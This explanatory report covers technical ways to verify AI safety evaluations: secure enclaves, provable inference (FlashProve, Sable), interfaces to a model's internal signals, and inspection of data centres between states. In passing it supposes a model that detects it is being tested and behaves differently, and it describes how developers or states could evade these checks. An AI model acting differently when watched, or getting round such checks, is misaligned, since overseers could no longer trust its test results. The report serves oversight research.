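In November 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would go further. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs, and would let the government block risky training. Anthropic's voluntary promise would become a duty for its competitors too, which would give Anthropic an obvious commercial advantage because it already hosts evaluators. But the law would also solve the main problem with the OpenAI pilots, where the company being assessed can refuse access without breaking any rule. At the start of December it was still a proposal.

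## Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs for testing AI models

The assessors inside OpenAI have to trust that the company is showing them the right model, and OpenAI has to trust them with its secrets. The public has to trust both. Special chips and cryptography can replace some of this trust with automated checks. They are good at showing that a particular test ran on a particular model, but they can't show whether it was a good test.

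### One confidential test, step by step

In a confidential test, the evaluator hides its questions from the developer, and the developer hides its model's weights from the evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the test in a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

A full test would go like this:

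1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to that exact model.
2. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software.
3. The chip signs a list of hashes of the software it is running. This is hardware attestation. Both sides compare the hashes with the ones they expected.
4. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in its encrypted questions and the code that grades the answers.
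5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave checks the weights against the published hash, runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score. It then shuts down and destroys its encryption keys.

The published hash is added to the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe. Without it, nobody could later confirm that the score came from the model the public uses.

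| | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The score, if the two sides agree to share it | The questions |
| Evaluator | The score, and which software ran | The weights |
| Owner of the computer | That a test took place, and how long it took | The questions or the weights |
| Public | Whatever the two sides publish | Everything else |

The chip's signature is good evidence because each chip signs with secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each side sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the signed list, so nobody can pass off an old list as a new one.

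A hash identifies software but doesn't show what it does, so the two sides need public source code that anyone can build into an identical file. Huawei could not consistently build identical files from the source code of its own products.

The code that runs a model may also contain trade secrets. The developer can black out parts of it if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include functions that add or multiply numbers, but not functions that send data over a network. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code won't leak the evaluator's questions, without knowing what the code calculates.

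The two sides choose in advance who receives the result, so they could agree to have the enclave publish it automatically. That would make a bad score much harder to suppress. But whoever rents the computer can still switch it off, so it would be safer for the evaluator to rent it.

### The trial on a Google model

Trask and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The enclave released the encrypted answers rather than only a score, and staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, decrypted and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret questions.

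This was a big advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute, which used the old and tiny GPT-2 model and five rows of test data. But AVERI still had to trust Google a great deal. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because making the code use only open-source functions would have taken a lot of engineering. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud computers, and supplied the service that checked the chip's signature.

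An enclave should keep its data secret unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. But code that nobody has inspected could in principle leak the questions without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to address them. Even so, the trial probably protected the questions better than the usual arrangement, in which the developer promises not to keep them.

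The researchers put the trial's extra computing at less than 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia, which made the chip, rather than measuring it themselves. They said legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing. They published no scores, so the trial shows that such a test can be run but not how safe Gemini is.

Larger models are harder to test this way. The chip in the trial had 80 GB of memory. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill five such chips and leave no memory for running the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that today's enclaves generally don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

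### Measuring what happens inside the model

A test score shows how a model behaved but not why. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing a model only by its answers to doing biology without a microscope. They describe several ways to look inside the model. For example, an evaluator can add a chosen pattern to the model's internal calculations and watch how its behaviour changes. If an evaluator could find the pattern that appears when a model classifies its input as a test, the evaluator could suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse.

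Developers rarely let outsiders examine the internals of their models because doing so could expose trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe such access to leading models as highly limited. Under a 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the model would run in an enclave, and evaluators would measure its internal signals through a standard interface without seeing its weights. A separate system would control how much information could leave the enclave.

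Limiting how much information an evaluator can take out protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose a model has 400 billion weights stored at four bits each, or 200 GB. If the evaluator can take out only 1 MB of results, it can't get more than 1/200,000 of the weights, whatever questions it asks. But 1 MB is enough to describe the model's design or a valuable training trick, so someone would still need to check what the results reveal, as statistical agencies do.

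The proposal describes enclaves as ready for use, but the interface is only a design and has yet to be built and tested. It suggests starting with a small pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A developer could pass a secure test with one model and serve the public a different one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve that could detect this switch. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then sends a reply with a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. The proof is zero-knowledge, like the warhead protocols, so it reveals nothing else about the weights.

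Such a proof is useful only if checking it is much easier than running the model. Most of the work in running a model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick way to check a multiplication. Suppose a company says that A times B equals C. The checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, but the check takes only 300 million. If C is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail. For example, if all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number of about two billion, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. FlashProve's more elaborate checks also cover the other steps of the calculation, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

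Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip produced proofs for about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. This took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB, and checking it took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

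At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The only other system to have proved this model's output, an older one, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

FlashProve requires too much computation to use on every reply, but it is practical for a safety test. One chip would take about 26 hours to prove an evaluation with 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would fill 188 GB, and one ordinary computer could check them in about two days.

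Another prototype, from the company MoonMath.ai, proves more of each reply but hides less. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes proofs for a model with 32 billion parameters that took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. They cover every token of a reply, including any random choices the model made. But they aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

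Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, also lists what FlashProve leaves out. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and the proof still passes if someone cuts a reply short.

Both systems also replace the model's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI chips can give slightly different results depending on the order in which they add numbers. This changes the model a little. FlashProve's most likely next token differed from the ordinary model's in 6.8% of cases on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. For Sable the figure was about 14%. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version to the public for the proof to apply to the model people use.

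| Method | Status | Largest model tested | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in an enclave | Working trial | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size not published) | Under 5%, according to Nvidia |
| Interface for internal signals | Design | None | Unknown |
| FlashProve | Working prototype | 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times the normal chip time |
| Sable | Working prototype | 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times the normal running time |

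### Flawed chips and flawed proofs

Enclaves work only if the chip's keys stay secret. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys that let them forge attestations from Intel chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop people who can physically tamper with the computer.

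That reply is reasonable for a bank renting computers from a cloud company it mostly trusts, but less reassuring for an evaluator whose test runs in the developer's own data centre. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. An evaluator could also insist that the test run at a cloud company with no stake in the result.

An enclave also protects only what is inside it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets, then watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them, including one that apparently ran only enclaves. A prompt can also leak from the services around the chips, so this doesn't mean that anyone broke the chips themselves.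 Miller explains that providers can keep public logs of attestations and code changes, which let auditors check later what ran on a particular day.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, but the software that checks them can have bugs. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditing tool found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a system that proves a program ran correctly. Someone could have used the flaw to "prove" false statements in programs that relied on the library. OpenVM's developers have fixed it.

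To address this risk, Anthropic proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. It also wrote a slow second checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

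### Checking AI agreements between rival states

Suppose two rival states agree to use certain data centres only to run approved models, not to train new ones. Neither will let the other read its data or trust chips that the other could have altered. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation alone probably won't be enough when a state controls the data centre. The inspecting state also needs some evidence from outside the chips.

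*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to verify AI computations without chips that both sides trust. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, record what goes in and out of the servers. Inspectors evaluate these records in a facility with no outside connection. Powerful computers there repeat the calculations, while much simpler devices handle the tasks both sides must trust, such as comparing results and controlling what information leaves the facility.

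An inspection might go like this:

1. The taps record each request and reply.
2. The host state commits to the records by giving the inspectors a hash of them.
3. The inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. The host takes those records, and the model it says it used, to the isolated facility.
5. The computers there run the same requests again and compare the results with the records.
6. The inspectors learn only how many records matched.

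The host has to commit before the inspectors choose, or it could tidy up only the sampled records, as KPMG did with its audits.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If a share f of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance is about the same for a billion records as for a million. Rerunning 300 out of a million similar requests adds 0.03% to the computing.

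Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If only 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one. The inspectors could therefore easily miss a few forbidden requests, but not a training run that used a substantial share of the data centre.

The calculation also assumes that the inspectors recognise every false record they check. But a rerun may not exactly match even an honest record, because of the same differences in arithmetic that complicate cryptographic proofs. If the inspectors allow for small mismatches and so miss half of the false records they check, the chance of catching a host with 1% false records falls from 95% to 78%. A host could also hide some extra work within the allowed differences. Researchers are developing ways to make reruns match exactly, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a prototype.

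Sampling also can't find activity that the taps never recorded, such as secret work a server might do between requests. Mauricio Baker has suggested testing the computers' memory. In one version, inspectors would ask a computer to store random data and return some of it on demand, which would leave less memory free for secret work. Other researchers are measuring how much power the chips use. This gives only a rough picture, but states may accept it more easily because it reveals fewer secrets.

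The whole system is still a plan, with zero-knowledge proofs as a possible alternative to the isolated facility if they become good enough. Anthropic likewise suggests that FlashProve could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. With proofs, the host would not have to hand over its model, but at current costs a state could afford them only for a small sample of its computing.

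### What a proof leaves out

A proof can establish that a computation took place, but not whether it was the right test. In the Bayes example, 60 of the strict inspector's 820 passes, or about 7%, went to models with a serious problem. Suppose 20 of those 60 passed only because the developer submitted a safer model for testing. A perfect proof of which model was tested would catch all 20, lowering the chance of a problem after a pass to 5%. It would not catch the other 40, which passed because the test missed their faults.

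Secret questions stop a developer from training the model on the answers, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. An interface to the model's internal signals would give evaluators a better chance of noticing this, though they would still need skill to interpret the signals.

A proof about one model also can't show that no other model exists. A developer could pass every test with its public model while using a more dangerous one internally, and a state could run an undeclared data centre. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. Supporters of these methods therefore want to combine them with physical measurements and other evidence, which for a data centre could include satellite images and records of chip sales. A small model on a few hidden chips would be much harder to find.
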